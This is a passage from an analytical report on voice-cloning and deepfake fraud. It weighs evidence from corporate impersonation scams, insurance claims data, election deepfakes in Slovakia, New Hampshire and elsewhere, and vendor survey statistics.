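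The investigation offers little evidence of cloning. La Repubblica's *Fake Crosetto scam, the hunt for money* (2025) reported that investigators were doing little to pursue the AI theory. At least two of the callers spoke "perfect Italian", and they may have used software to disguise their voices, which is different from copying someone else's. The gang also made the ministry's number appear on victims' phones. One caller played a ministry official named Montalbano and another played a general, and neither had to sound like anyone the victims knew.

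The same script had worked without voice cloning. In 2015 and 2016, fraudsters posing as the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, asked wealthy people for money to ransom hostages and wore a mask of his face on video calls. They took more than €50 million, and a Paris court convicted two men in 2020.

Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, was the only person known to have paid in the Crosetto case. By 20 February, banks had frozen €980,000 in Dutch accounts and were returning it to him, according to ANSA (2025). The fraudsters showed an alarming ability to reach powerful people, but the lasting financial loss was probably close to zero.

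Ferrari and WPP lost nothing to suspected voice-cloning frauds. In May 2024 The Guardian reported that fraudsters had set up a Microsoft Teams meeting in the name of Mark Read, then chief executive of the advertising group WPP. They used a cloned voice and YouTube footage of another executive, and impersonated Read in the meeting's chat. In July Bloomberg reported that a caller imitating Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, had hung up when an executive asked which book Vigna had recently recommended. The evidence for cloning was Read's warning to colleagues in the WPP case and an executive's impression that the voice sounded slightly mechanical in the Ferrari case. Companies have more reason to publicize frauds they stopped than frauds that cost them money, so the public record may understate how often such attempts succeed.

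### The $129 million indictment

In the largest case, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges on 5 November 2026 against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The prosecutors allege that the three men and their partners used AI to impersonate real people and took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes both voice and video fakes. Police in Spain and Britain have arrested the men, and the United States is seeking their extradition. No court has tried the charges, and Sheetrit's lawyers deny them.

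*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how one approach in the indictment began. In October 2024 an employee of a New York investment bank received an email, apparently from the chief executive, about a confidential deal. It came through an electronic signature service with a non-disclosure agreement attached, and it named an outside lawyer to call that day. The plot closely resembles the 2020 fraud, with an executive to give the order and a lawyer to handle the payment. The non-disclosure agreement also gave the employee a reason not to check with anyone.

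Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, lists some of the alleged losses: about $11.5 million at a British technology company, $5.2 million at a Florida pet food company, nearly $5 million at a Missouri hospital system and about $4.6 million at a Massachusetts mutual fund company. Heaton says the fraud worked because payment procedures accepted a convincing voice as authorization for a transfer.

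This may be the best evidence so far of large company losses involving synthetic impersonation. Prosecutors may have devices, software accounts or recordings that would settle whether AI was used, evidence that investigators in the older cases apparently lacked. A trial could also establish how many of the payments followed a cloned voice and how many followed only emails and an ordinary phone call.

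CaraComp's *Deepfake Impersonation* (2026) reports a still larger loss, in which voice cloning helped criminals move about €95 million out of an Italian bank. This claim deserves less weight for now because CaraComp sells face recognition software, and an account from a company in that business is not enough to confirm a loss of that size.

### How a cloned voice disappears from a claim

Suppose a finance manager hears a clone of the chief executive's voice and wires $400,000 to a criminal. The company may first turn to its cyber insurance, but DeField, Weeks and Moore (2026) explain in *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* that many standard cyber policies exclude payments an employee was tricked into making. Cyber insurers often expect the company's crime policy to cover these payments. Standard crime policies may exclude them too, unless the company has bought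 an endorsement (a clause that changes the cover).

Even with an endorsement, the insurer may pay only part of the loss. These policies often limit cover for such fraud to $250,000 or less, well below the policy's overall limit. The company must also bear the first part of any loss, called the retention. DeField and colleagues give the example of a policy with a $100,000 limit for fraudulent transfers and a $1 million retention. Under those terms, the company with the $400,000 loss would receive nothing and might never file a claim. The insurer may also refuse to pay if the policy required a call-back and the manager skipped it.

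If the company does file a claim, the insurer has to decide which part of the policy applies, such as "computer fraud", "funds transfer fraud" or "fraudulent instruction". These labels describe how the money left, so a payment ordered by a cloned voice would fit the same label as one ordered by a forged email. The insurer needs to know who authorized the payment and whether the company followed the required checks. It usually doesn't need to know whether the voice was synthetic, so it has little reason to pay for a forensic examination.

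When a fraud uses several methods, a correct label can also leave out the deepfake. The Arup fraud, for example, could count as phishing because it began with an email, or as social engineering because it worked by deceiving an employee.

Police statistics can omit AI use for the same reason. Hong Kong police kept separate figures for deepfake fraud from 2023, but they do not keep them for AI-assisted blackmail. In the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, a reply to legislators in July 2026, officials explained that AI is "merely one of the tools" for committing crime, not a category of crime. That is a sensible way to organize criminal law, but it means there is no count of how many of the 2,143 blackmail cases police received between January 2025 and May 2026 involved AI.

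### What the claims show

The most useful recent figures come from Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), which covers claims from more than 100,000 policyholders during 2025. Coalition sells cyber insurance in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. The table combines the shares from Business Insurance's *Business email compromise tops cyber claims* (2026) with the losses from Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026).

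| Type of claim | Share of claims | Change in frequency | Average loss | Change in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 31% | +15% | $27,000 | −28% |
| Funds transfer fraud | 27% | −18% | $141,000 | −14% |
| Ransomware | 21% | Almost none | $262,000 | −19% |
| Other losses to the company itself | 17% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Claims by outside parties | 4% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
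| All claims | 100% | +3% | $116,000 | −19% |

The five categories cover every claim, and none is for deepfakes. Coalition also uses "business email compromise" differently from the FBI. It seems to apply the term mainly to break-ins to email accounts, and to count money stolen afterwards as funds transfer fraud. That would explain why its average loss is only $27,000, while the FBI's complaints average more than $120,000.

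Most successful calls from a fake chief executive should appear in insurance data as claims for funds transfer fraud. In 2025, 0.42 percent of policyholders made such a claim. Multiplying that rate by the average loss gives about $590 per policyholder, down 30 percent from about $840 the year before. Cloning software was cheap, convincing and widely available during this period. If cloned voices were causing widespread successful fraud against ordinary companies, these figures should have been among the first to rise.

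The fall is good evidence about Coalition's customers, most of whom are probably small companies, but weaker evidence about everyone else. Coalition warns its customers about security weaknesses, and criminals may have moved to companies with less protection or more money. By contrast, companies reported higher losses from business email compromise to the FBI in 2025 than in 2022. Better payment checks may also have hidden some of the harm from cloning.

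Coalition's breakdown does set a rough upper limit on claims involving cloned voices. Social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person, caused 71 percent of funds transfer fraud, with an average loss of $127,000. That is about 300 claims and $38 million per 100,000 policyholders. Even if all of them had involved a cloned voice, they would have been only about a fifth of all claims. The true share is likely far smaller, since 52 percent of funds transfer fraud began with a compromised email account.

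Another 39 percent of funds transfer frauds involved no confirmed email compromise. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) attributes this pattern to criminals who use stolen login details to attack financial systems directly, though some of these frauds could have involved phone calls with a cloned voice. In 20 percent of cases, the criminals sent false instructions straight to the bank, so there was no company employee to deceive with a clone of the chief executive's voice. This was the more expensive method, costing an average of $218,000.

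Other insurance data are no more specific about voices. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* names deepfakes of finance chiefs' voices as a threat, but its tables divide claims by region, company size and year. In its example of social engineering, an employee changed a supplier's bank details after a forged email, at a cost of more than $100,000. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study*, which draws on 10,402 claims, groups email compromise, phishing and bank fraud together as social engineering.

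*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), published by the insurers' Geneva Association, discusses how generative AI could improve malware, phishing messages and automated attacks. Staff at Allianz, Beazley, Chubb, Coalition and Munich Re helped with the study, which does not include a count of deepfake claims. The clearest number from any insurer is still the one Kirsch gave in 2019, when Euler Hermes, part of the Allianz group, had handled one claim that it attributed to AI.

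Insurers have a strong reason to get the amounts right, because they pay the claims and use them to set next year's prices. But they also choose how to present the results. Coalition warns that businesses are twice as likely to have a cyber incident as they were five years ago, and credits its "Active Insurance" with protecting its customers. It did not compare its customers with similar companies insured elsewhere, so its claim counts deserve more trust than its explanation of them.

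### What deepfake insurance covers

Insurers have begun to name deepfakes in their policies. Thiel, in *Deepfakes Put Insurers in Deep Water*, reports that Coalition offers cover specifically for deepfake incidents and that Chubb has added them to its endorsement for social engineering fraud. Insurers have no settled rule for which type of policy covers such losses. A faked recording of a chief executive could lead to a stolen payment, a defamation claim or a lawsuit against the directors, and each could fall under a different policy. The law firm Kennedys warns in *Deepfake deception* that insurers may move deepfake losses into narrower crime, fraud or media cover, or leave them uncovered.

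Some of the new wording may only confirm cover that customers already had. In 2024 Coalition introduced an AI endorsement specifying that funds transfer fraud includes instructions delivered by deepfake. If the old policy covered any fraudulent instruction, the endorsement settles a possible dispute without adding much risk for the insurer. It also puts any resulting claim in the general category for funds transfer fraud.

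Chubb says its cyber policies already address incidents related to AI, and it advises customers to assess separate AI endorsements and limits carefully. Chubb competes with companies that sell such endorsements, but the advice is sound because a clause that provides $250,000 for deepfake fraud could leave a customer worse off if a broader clause would have paid $1 million.

Thiel gives no price for either product, so their launch reveals little about expected losses. Coalition's claims suggest that the cover could be very cheap to provide. With 0.3 percent of policyholders losing an average of $127,000 to social engineering, the expected loss is about $380 per policyholder a year. If one in ten of those frauds used a cloned voice, a share invented for illustration, the expected loss from cloning would be $38. An insurer could add cover for cloning to an existing policy at that cost and advertise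 it as a topical feature.

A separate premium for deepfake cover would be more informative. If an insurer charged $100 a year for $250,000 of cover and expected at least to break even, it would have to expect fewer than one full payout a year per 2,500 customers. Even then, part of the price would reflect uncertainty, because insurers have few past claims to work from and one criminal group can attack many of their customers at once.

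### When one fraud changes the total

A single case can account for most of the money lost to deepfake fraud, as it did in Hong Kong. Police there recorded three cases between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024. The losses were HK$200 million at Arup, almost HK$4 million at the trading company and HK$200,000 in loan applications made with swapped faces. Arup accounted for 98 percent of the total. If its employee had phoned the finance chief in Britain, the total would have been about one-fiftieth as large, even though just as many criminals would have been using deepfakes.

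The effect is visible even in the total for all online fraud. Lo (2024) reported that Hong Kong police handled 13,097 cases in the first five months of 2024, less than 1 percent more than in the same period a year earlier, while losses rose by 37 percent to HK$2.2 billion. A police source attributed part of the increase in losses to two deepfake cases. If these were the Arup and trading company cases, they account for about a third of the increase, and losses would still have risen by about 24 percent without them.

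A single large loss can change insurance averages just as sharply. If Coalition had exactly 100,000 policyholders, its funds transfer fraud claims totaled about $59 million in 2025. One more loss the size of Arup's, counted in full, would raise the average from $141,000 to about $201,000, turning the 14 percent fall into a 23 percent rise. If the insurer counted only a payout capped at $250,000, the average would hardly change. Capped figures are better for tracking ordinary fraud from year to year, but they would leave out 99 percent of Arup's loss.

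The New York indictment could similarly affect estimates for the United States. The alleged $129 million is more than four times the $30.3 million in AI-related business email compromise that the FBI recorded for 2025. The figures cover different periods, and some of the victims were abroad. But if American companies lost even a quarter of the $129 million in 2025, this one group took more that year than the FBI's entire figure. Many of its victims must then have left AI out of their complaints or never complained to the FBI at all. If those payments followed cloned calls, the low estimate of $3 million for company losses to cloned voices would be far too low, though the high estimate of $121 million could still be right.

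## Cloned voices in elections and politics

A criminal who clones a finance chief's voice has to fool one employee. Someone who clones a politician's voice to change an election has to fool thousands of voters by a fixed date, while journalists and the politician can say publicly that the recording is fake. For such a plan to work, someone must make the fake and get it to voters, who must believe it and then vote differently or stay at home, all before a correction reaches them. The effect is roughly

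votes changed = voters reached × share who believe it × share of believers who act on it.

Cloning makes a fake recording cheap to produce and may increase the share of listeners who believe it. It does little to increase how many people hear the recording or how many of those who believe it change their vote. Researchers can often estimate how many people a fake reached and how quickly someone corrected it, but they seldom know who believed it and almost never know whose vote it changed. In the two best-documented cases, the fakes reached voters, but there is little evidence that voters believed them or changed their votes as a result.

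### Slovakia, two days before the vote

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fabricated recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The clip showed only still photographs of the two with subtitles, so the deception depended on the sound, which was poor. The International Press Institute reported that Tódová said the voice sounded like hers, but the recording was so stupid that she laughed.

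Nobody has established exactly how the forger made the clip. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) quotes a data analyst who confirmed that it was fake but could not tell how its maker had used AI. The fact-checker who examined it for the news agency AFP knew of no reliable and affordable detection tool, so he consulted experts and pointed to the clip's unnatural intonation.

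Within a few hours, the clip had spread and the first correction had appeared. Someone created the file at about 10:00. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posted it on Telegram at 12:05, and Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at about 15:00. Denník N called it a hoax at 15:58, the police published a warning at 16:41, and AFP released a full analysis shortly before 22:00. A 48-hour ban on election coverage, which had just begun, probably limited how far broadcasters could repeat the correction, but it did not stop Denník N, the police and AFP from publishing theirs.

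AFP's fact-checker put the clip's total views at more than 100,000, about half of them on Marček's posts. Harabin's Telegram post had more than 13,000. Much larger numbers have circulated since. Savoia, a program assistant at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, wrote that "millions" heard this clip and another fake in which Šimečka promised to raise the price of beer. Slovakia has about 3.5 million Facebook users, so "millions" would mean that most of them had heard at least one of the two clips.

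Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, came second with 17.95 percent of the vote, behind the 22.94 percent won by Smer, the party of the former prime minister Robert Fico, according to The Slovak Spectator. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated that a digitally altered video had "swung" the election. Much of the suspicion came from two exit polls that had put Progressive Slovakia first. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) replies that Fico's distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

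The exit polls are also weak evidence because the pollsters questioned people who had just voted, a method The Slovak Spectator explained when it reported the Focus poll. If the recording had changed how those people voted, it would have changed their answers too, so it cannot explain a gap between the exit polls and the count. Polls taken before the recording appeared are a better comparison, and the table averages six that ended between 24 and 26 September.

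| Party | Average of six final polls | Exit poll, Focus | Exit poll, Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smer | 19.7% | 21.9% | 19.1% | 22.9% |
| Progressive Slovakia | 18.3% | 23.5% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Hlas | 13.1% | 12.2% | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Slovak National Party | 5.7% | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Republika | 7.4% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 4.8% |

Smer was already slightly ahead. Progressive Slovakia finished within half a point of its polling average, so the fake probably didn't lose it many voters. Smer did about three points better than its polls. A late swing could explain part of that, but not why both exit polls also understated Smer. Pollsters apparently had trouble reaching its voters all along. *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurare* (Dohnal, 2023) reports the same explanation from an analysis by the newspaper Sme. Smer may also have picked up supporters of the far-right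 Republika, which fell well short of its polls.

The known audience was also too small to explain the margin. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. If the recording had moved people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, each switch would have changed the margin by two votes, so about 74,000 people would have had to switch. That is nearly three-quarters of the audience, even if each of the 100,000 views came from a different voter.

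An effect far too small to change which party came first could still have changed who governed. Fico's Smer governed in coalition with Hlas and the Slovak National Party, and the Slovak National Party cleared the 5 percent threshold for entering parliament by only about 19,000 votes. If it had missed, Smer and Hlas would have held roughly 73 of the 150 seats, three short of a majority. There is no sign that such an effect carried the party over the threshold, since its result almost exactly matched the polls, but polls are not precise enough to rule out a difference of 19,000 votes.

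Afifi argues in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* that the effect was larger, and that the recording helped bring disenchanted voters to the polls for Fico. Afifi calls this analysis speculative because data are lacking. NDI, an American democracy-promotion group, found in *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* that about one in four voters were undecided going into the election, so there were voters left to influence. De Nadal and Jančárik emphasize how well the fake fitted existing beliefs. Before the vote, only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed stories about election manipulation. A recording that matches what people already believe can spread quickly among them without changing many votes.

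### New Hampshire's 9,581 calls

The evidence of voice cloning is much stronger in New Hampshire, because the people involved admitted it and investigators obtained their emails. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's Democratic presidential primary, voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice complained of "malarkey", one of Biden's favourite words, and told them to save their vote for November.

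The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged the calls. On Saturday morning he emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician, who used ElevenLabs software to make two versions and sent them back a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Kramer then gave a calling company a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to display the phone number of a former state party chair who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name. By 7:12 on Sunday evening the company had placed 9,581 of the roughly 25,000 calls Kramer had planned.

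Kramer told reporters that he paid $500 to have the calls sent, according to Reuters. If that was on top of the $150, distribution made up about three-quarters of a total cost of $650. The magician said the audio took him 20 minutes and $1 to make, as Tuquero (2024) reports in *‘Not the AI election’* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Distribution was cheap too, at about five cents a call. A robocall avoids the problem that Kapoor and Narayanan thought would limit misinformation, because the sender doesn't have to persuade anyone to share it.

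In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the call worked, arguing that it depended on voters believing the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. But campaigns often send recorded messages from politicians, and voters only had to think this was one of them, as at least one apparently did. When the former party chair returned a missed call that evening, a woman said she had received a call from President Biden and wanted to be taken off the list.

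The fake was also poorly hidden. The former chair got the first call from a puzzled recipient at about 6:17 p.m., minutes after the fake calls were due to start, and ten more by about eight. She reported them to the state attorney general on Monday morning. The White House confirmed the same day that the recording was fake, and national news covered it before the polls opened on Tuesday.

Fortune (2024) reports that Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, received roughly 79,000 write-in votes to about 24,000 for his nearest rival, Dean Phillips. The calls could not have changed the winner even if every one had kept a Biden voter at home, but they could still have reduced turnout. If one call in a hundred had worked, about 96 people would have stayed at home, too few to notice in a total of more than 120,000 voters.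 States record who votes, so researchers could look for an effect by comparing turnout among people on the call list with turnout among similar Democrats whom Kramer did not call.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The offence was displaying a false caller number with intent to defraud and cause harm, so the FCC could have brought much the same case if Kramer had used an impressionist instead of a cloned voice. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million.

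In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. They also argued that Biden was not a declared candidate and that the message never gave his name. None of these legal arguments depended on how Kramer had produced the voice.

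The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer. A report from the U.S. District Court (2025) recommended a default judgment against him on all four counts. The judge then ordered him to pay each of the three voters $7,500 and banned him from similar conduct nationwide, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Kramer has refused to pay the FCC's fine. A would-be imitator would learn from his case that investigators can trace such a call within weeks but that punishment is uncertain. Even so, nobody repeated the stunt during the 2024 campaign, according to Tuquero.

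### What the collections of cases contain

Two famous cases are too few to show how common such fakes are, so several groups collected as many as they could find. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 entries in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide. They judged whether the maker of each item had meant to deceive, and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI.

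"We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes" found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. In one of these, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. The other 39 included four financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive political fakes from a year of elections around the world. Each of the deceptive fakes would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to produce by older methods, such as hiring a voice actor or a video editor.

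That is a useful estimate of uplift, but money was not the only constraint. Kramer ordered his recording on a Saturday for use on the Sunday, and he might not have found a good, willing Biden impressionist in time. A few hundred dollars per fake also becomes a serious expense for someone who wants a thousand different ones. The database contains few examples of fakes made on that scale, perhaps because hardly anyone tried it or because reporters did not notice.

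Misleading media made without AI, known as cheap fakes, were much more common. The News Literacy Project, an American education group whose data Kapoor and Narayanan cite, found them seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. An edited recording has an advantage over any clone because the voice is real. In India, for example, someone cut the word "not" from a speech in which the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi said the prime minister, Narendra Modi, would not win.

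*Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorted 70 fakes from the 2024 US presidential race by whether they were realistic and whether they flattered their subject. The fakes came from Purdue University's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. Only 11.6 percent, or about eight, were both realistic and negative, the kind the forecasts described. Another 78.3 percent were plainly unrealistic, such as pictures of a candidate as a superhero. People who made the realistic attacks were no more likely to use new AI tools than traditional editing.

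The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI fakes and disinformation during the 2024 British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had changed a result. The institute had earlier found signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since the start of 2023. Its researchers were more worried about confusion over what was real and about abuse directed at candidates.

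Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the wider evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and concluded that fears about generative AI and elections had been overblown, mainly because mass persuasion is difficult whatever the tool. Simon, Altay, Kapoor and Narayanan had all published sceptical forecasts in 2023, so they were partly assessing their own predictions, which makes the separate findings from Purdue and the Alan Turing Institute more valuable. The four researchers' conclusions still deserve consideration, especially since Kapoor and Narayanan published their classification of every case.

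All these collections count fakes, so a joke seen by 200 people gets the same weight as the Slovak recording. A share of total exposure would be a better measure. The closest figure is from Meta, which said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the major elections of 2024. But this is a share of items rated rather than views, and Meta would face criticism if the number were high.

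Tuquero also quotes Daniel Schiff, a co-founder of the Purdue database, who thinks that new state laws, platform rules and public attention helped prevent worse harm. They may have, but most of the specific examples concern images. Meta and OpenAI, for instance, say their tools refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of candidates. These examples don't show that anyone prevented a wave of cloned voices.

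### Why the closest calls were recordings

The published summaries of these collections mostly do not separate audio from video, which matters because the strongest negative finding applies only to video. *The Deepfakes We Missed* found no documented case in the major elections of 2024 in which a synthetic video changed a result, and it deliberately excluded audio from that claim. Its leading candidate for an exception is the Slovak recording.

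Audio has some advantages over video for a forger. Viewers expect a video of a politician to show a moving mouth and a real place, but a secretly recorded conversation can plausibly be muffled and have no picture. The Slovak forger needed only two photographs to go with the audio. A phone call needs no picture, and it reaches people one at a time, so nobody else can add a comment saying that it is fake.

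*Deepfakes, Democracy, and the Ethics of Synthetic Media* reports that before Pakistan's general election in February 2024, synthetic recordings appeared to show leaders of the opposition party PTI, including the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan, calling for a boycott. Like the Biden call, the recordings targeted supporters of the politicians being imitated. Candidates backed by PTI still won more seats than any single party. PTI had already used an authorized clone of Khan's voice to deliver speeches he wrote in prison, so his supporters had reason to know that such recordings were possible.

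Fake recordings can affect more than votes. In a fake recording from November 2023, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, seemed to dismiss Armistice commemorations and give priority to a pro-Palestinian march. Khan later told the BBC that the recording had nearly caused serious disorder. No election was near, so a study of election results would miss this case.

### The elections of 2025 and 2026

The Irish presidential election of October 2025 came very close to the scenario that Chesney and Citron had described. Days before the vote, a fabricated news bulletin used video and cloned voices to imitate well-known presenters and show the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, announcing that she had withdrawn. Connolly denounced it and won with about 63 percent of the vote. A false withdrawal is easier to refute than an allegation about a private conversation, because the candidate only has to say that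 she is still running.

In the United States, campaigns and party organizations increasingly published fakes under their own names. Wack and colleagues list examples from 2025, including realistic deepfakes by Andrew Cuomo's team during the race for mayor of New York. Some attacked his opponent Zohran Mamdani, who won the election, and others showed Cuomo working various city jobs. In October 2025, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video in which a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke words that the real Schumer had said in an interview with a news outlet.

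A year before the November 2026 midterms, Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a similar fake. In his video, a synthetic version of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff mocked farmers in words Ossoff had never said. The forecasters had mostly imagined that anonymous forgers and foreign agents would make such fakes. A campaign that releases a fake under its own name is easier to hold responsible, but it also has money and followers to help spread it.

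The 2026 midterms are too recent to judge the way researchers judged the 2024 election. Tuquero's review appeared about six weeks after that election, and Wack and colleagues published theirs a year after it. A fair count for 2026 would also have to cover hundreds of House and state races, which have fewer reporters to notice a fake and take fewer votes to swing.

### Officials' voices in private messages

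In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April someone had been impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials and their contacts. The sender built trust and then tried to move the conversation to another platform, where a malicious link could give access to the target's accounts. In December 2025 the FBI updated its warning to say that the activity dated back to at least 2023.

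In late May The Wall Street Journal reported that senators, governors and business executives had received messages and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and that some had heard a voice that sounded like hers. In June someone posing as Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal, and left voicemails for at least two of them. A US official told the Associated Press that the Rubio attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

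These attempts resemble company fraud more than election interference. The impostor needs to fool only one well-chosen person, who knows the voice from a few meetings or television. A public correction is unlikely to arrive in time because nobody else hears the message. Voicemails leave a recording for investigators, unlike most scam calls. Possible harms, such as the theft of a contact list or the disclosure of a diplomatic confidence, would not appear in a count of election deepfakes or in the FBI's table of losses.

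The technique can also include video. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba. The caller's politically loaded questions made Cardin suspicious, and he ended the call.

### Private channels and narrow margins

Researchers can miss much of a fake's spread when people share it in private, as happened in Slovakia. Kőváry Sólymos searched Facebook with CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for researchers at the time, which covered pages, public groups and verified profiles. The search found only 20 posts about the recording, although AFP's figures show that it had more than 100,000 views. People had shared it mainly from personal accounts. Neither count would have included chain emails or closed Telegram groups. De Nadal and Jančárik similarly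 criticize studies that report low exposure to misinformation, because those studies often cover countries where people trust the news more than Slovaks do.

This is a good objection to any claim about how many fakes exist or how many people heard them. It is a weaker objection to claims about large effects, because those would show up in the vote count however the recording spread. If a hidden recording had driven 5 percent of voters away from Progressive Slovakia, the party would have finished well below its polls. Private sharing could still conceal an effect of a few thousand votes.

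A few thousand votes can be enough. Suppose that 100,000 voters hear a fake, 40 percent believe it and 2 percent of the believers switch from one leading candidate to the other. All three numbers are invented. The result is

100,000 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 800 switches,

which changes the margin by 1,600 votes. That would have made no difference to who came first in Slovakia. But in 2024 a Democrat won California's 13th congressional district by 187 votes, and in 2020 a Republican won Iowa's 2nd by six.

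Chesney and Citron were right that a fake could tip an election. In a race close enough for that, so could many other things, such as rain, a long queue at one polling station or an ordinary false leaflet. The fake must also reach voters in the right district, and a House race has a much smaller audience than a presidential one. Researchers could probably not prove that a fake had changed the result, so the lack of a proven case is almost no evidence about rare small effects, though it is good evidence against frequent large ones.

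### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Politicians have already tried to exploit the "liar's dividend" by dismissing real evidence as AI-generated. Tuquero lists three attempts by American candidates. Donald Trump falsely claimed that a montage of his gaffes was AI-generated, and later said the same of a photograph of the crowd at a rally for his opponent, Kamala Harris. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. Robinson lost heavily, so the excuse evidently didn't save his campaign, though nobody knows how many people believed it.

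Politicians don't need good cloning software to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. In 2017 The New York Times reported that Trump had privately questioned whether the *Access Hollywood* recording, in which he boasted about groping women, was authentic, a year after he had apologized for it. Cheap cloning makes such a denial more plausible, but some supporters would have accepted it anyway. *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* (Schneier, 2025) argues that people often share political material to show which side they are on, whether or not it is true. People may reject genuine recordings for the same reason.

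De Nadal and Jančárik point out that politicians can present a fake as genuine and claim to believe it, a variation that Chesney and Citron's phrase does not cover. In the Slovak case, Marček left his post up after Facebook had labelled it false. He told Kőváry Sólymos that he picks what he likes from about 300 messages and posts it.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno report survey experiments that tested false denials on more than 15,000 American adults. When participants read about a real scandal, a politician who called the story misinformation kept more support than one who did not respond, but the denial did not help when participants watched a video of the scandal. The experiments did not test audio, so it is unclear whether a denial would help against a leaked sound recording, which gives listeners more than a written report but no face to check.

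## How vendor statistics on voice fraud are produced and repeated

Five statistics recur in articles about voice-cloning fraud: one adult in four has experienced it, 77 percent of victims lost money, three seconds of audio are enough to copy a voice, deepfake attacks rose 1,300 percent in a year, and AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. All five come from companies that sell protection or advice. McAfee, which sells security software and identity monitoring to consumers, published the first three together in May 2023. The consultancy Deloitte, which advises banks on fraud, published the $40 billion projection in 2024. Pindrop, which sells software that call centres use to check callers' identities and detect synthetic speech, published the 1,300 percent figure in 2025.

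A commercial motive does not make a figure wrong. Insurers have one too, but they lose money if they miscount claims, while McAfee faces no similar loss if it overstates the number of victims.

### One adult in four

McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023) presents the results of an online survey. A market research company emailed invitations in seven countries between 13 and 19 April 2023, and 7,054 adults completed the questionnaire, about 1,000 in each country. One question was "Have you or someone you know experienced an AI Voice Scam?" Ten percent said it had happened to them and 15 percent said it had happened to someone they knew, and McAfee added the two figures together.

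Adding them inflates the result because many people can know the same victim. Suppose that 1 percent of people have received such a call, and that everyone has 15 friends and relatives who would mention it. The share of people who know at least one recipient is then

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14 percent,

which is very close to McAfee's 15 percent. If 10 percent of people had received such a call, the same formula would give 79 percent. The formula is crude, since some victims keep quiet and others belong to the same family, but it suggests that the 10 percent is too high.

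The worldwide figure is also a simple average of seven countries, where the share of respondents who said it had happened to them ranged from 3 percent in Japan to 20 percent in India. In the United States, 14 percent said it had happened to them, and another 18 percent said they knew someone it had happened to.

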